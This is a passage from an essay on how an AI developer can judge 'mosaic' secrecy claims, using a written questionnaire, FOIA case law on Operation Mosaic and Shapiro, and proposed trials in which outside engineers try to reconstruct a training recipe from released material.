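A developer can avoid the courts' difficulties by requiring anyone who makes a mosaic claim to answer a few questions in writing. The table applies these questions to two of the twelve assets in the worked example, assuming the company has already published its posting for subject experts (F).

| Question | Evaluation list (G) | Open-source utility (K) |
|---|---|---|
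| Which fact needs protection? | The developer is writing chemistry questions for reinforcement learning | "Our engineering priorities" |
| Which assets complete the revealing set? | The data invoice (E) and the posting (F) | None identified |
| Who could assemble them? | A rival that obtains the invoice from the vendor or a thief | "Competitors" |
| What does the asset add to public information? | Which of the advertised fields the developer is testing | Nothing specific |
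| When does the restriction end? | When the developer announces the project, or after nine months | No date |

The claim about the evaluation list passes, although a manager might still decide that keeping the list secret is not worth the trouble. The claim about the utility fails at the first question, because "engineering priorities" is too vague for anyone to judge whether the utility reveals them. If the answers remain this vague, the company should publish the utility.

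The Fourth Circuit held that Marchetti could repeat what was already public, but that rumours did not count as disclosure, because an insider's confirmation adds to them. If rivals are already 90 per cent sure that an unreleased model uses a certain number format, a file that confirms it removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit if they had no idea either way. The company therefore has less reason to restrict the file.

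Without end dates, restrictions accumulate. A company that adds 20 restrictions a month and never removes any has 720 after three years. If each one expires after nine months unless renewed, the company has about 180 at any time, not counting renewals. Anyone who wants to renew a restriction should have to answer the questions again.

The company could also adopt Perlin's proposal and ask for the probability that a capable rival would infer the secret. Nobody can check such an estimate in a court case, but a company can test it by asking people to try to infer the secret.

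### A reconstruction trial

In 1982, William Webster, then the FBI's director, wrote an article about an FBI test called "Operation Mosaic". He discussed how records released under FOIA could be combined with later releases, or with a requester's own knowledge, to expose informants and investigations. The D.C. Circuit described the article in its 2019 ruling in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*.

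Gradecki (2016) requested the FBI's records of the test in *Operation Mosaic*, writing that no details or results had ever been made public. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents. In a case over similar requests by Ryan Shapiro, the D.C. Circuit found the FBI had not adequately explained why it rejected files its own search had marked as relevant. Without the records, outsiders can't tell whether the people assembling the pieces already knew the answers, which would have made the task much easier.

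An AI developer could run a better trial. Before it starts, someone who knows the secret would write down the facts that participants must reconstruct and how to score their answers. For the recipe with six design choices and four options each, the score could be the number of choices they identify correctly. The participants should be skilled engineers who have not worked on the project, and they should have a fixed amount of time and the AI tools a rival would have. They should state how confident they are in each answer.

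The developer then gives different teams different material.

| Team | Material | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public information only | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Public information and all the internal assets in the lowest tier | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | The same as team 2, with the restricted assets added | 5 of 6 |

Someone guessing at random would get 1.5 choices right on average, and five or more right only about once in 216 attempts. Team 2's score is therefore unlikely to be luck. Its lead over team 1 suggests that the lowest tier reveals much of the recipe. Team 3 did no better than team 2, so restricting the extra assets may protect very little. The developer should repeat the trial with several teams of each kind, since one team may be more skilled than another.

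If team 2 succeeds, the developer can ask it which files it relied on, remove them one at a time and give each reduced collection to a new team. This could reveal combinations that nobody had listed. It could also show that a file everyone considered dangerous makes no difference, in which case the developer can lower that file's tier.

A successful reconstruction would prove only that the material was enough for that team, with its tools, to identify the developer's training choices. A rival might be unable to obtain the internal files or, if the developer had selected them for the team, might not recognise the right ones among thousands. The team might also be unable to reproduce the method it identified. To test that, it would have to train a small model and match the developer's results, and even then the recipe might fail at full scale without the developer's data and experience.

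Failure would prove less, partly because a rival may know something the teams don't, and partly because teams can fail by chance. If each team had a 63 per cent chance of success, three independent teams would all fail about one time in 20. Ten failures would be better evidence, but even ten teams would all fail about one time in 20 if each had a 26 per cent chance of success. AI models could make many more attempts at little cost, but repeated runs of one model would miss the same things, so a hundred failures might be little better evidence than a few.

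The developer should protect a successful team's report as carefully as the recipe, and remember that the participants now know it too. It should also keep the exact files the teams used. When a more capable AI model appears, the developer can repeat the trial on the same files to see whether a combination that was safe a year earlier still is.
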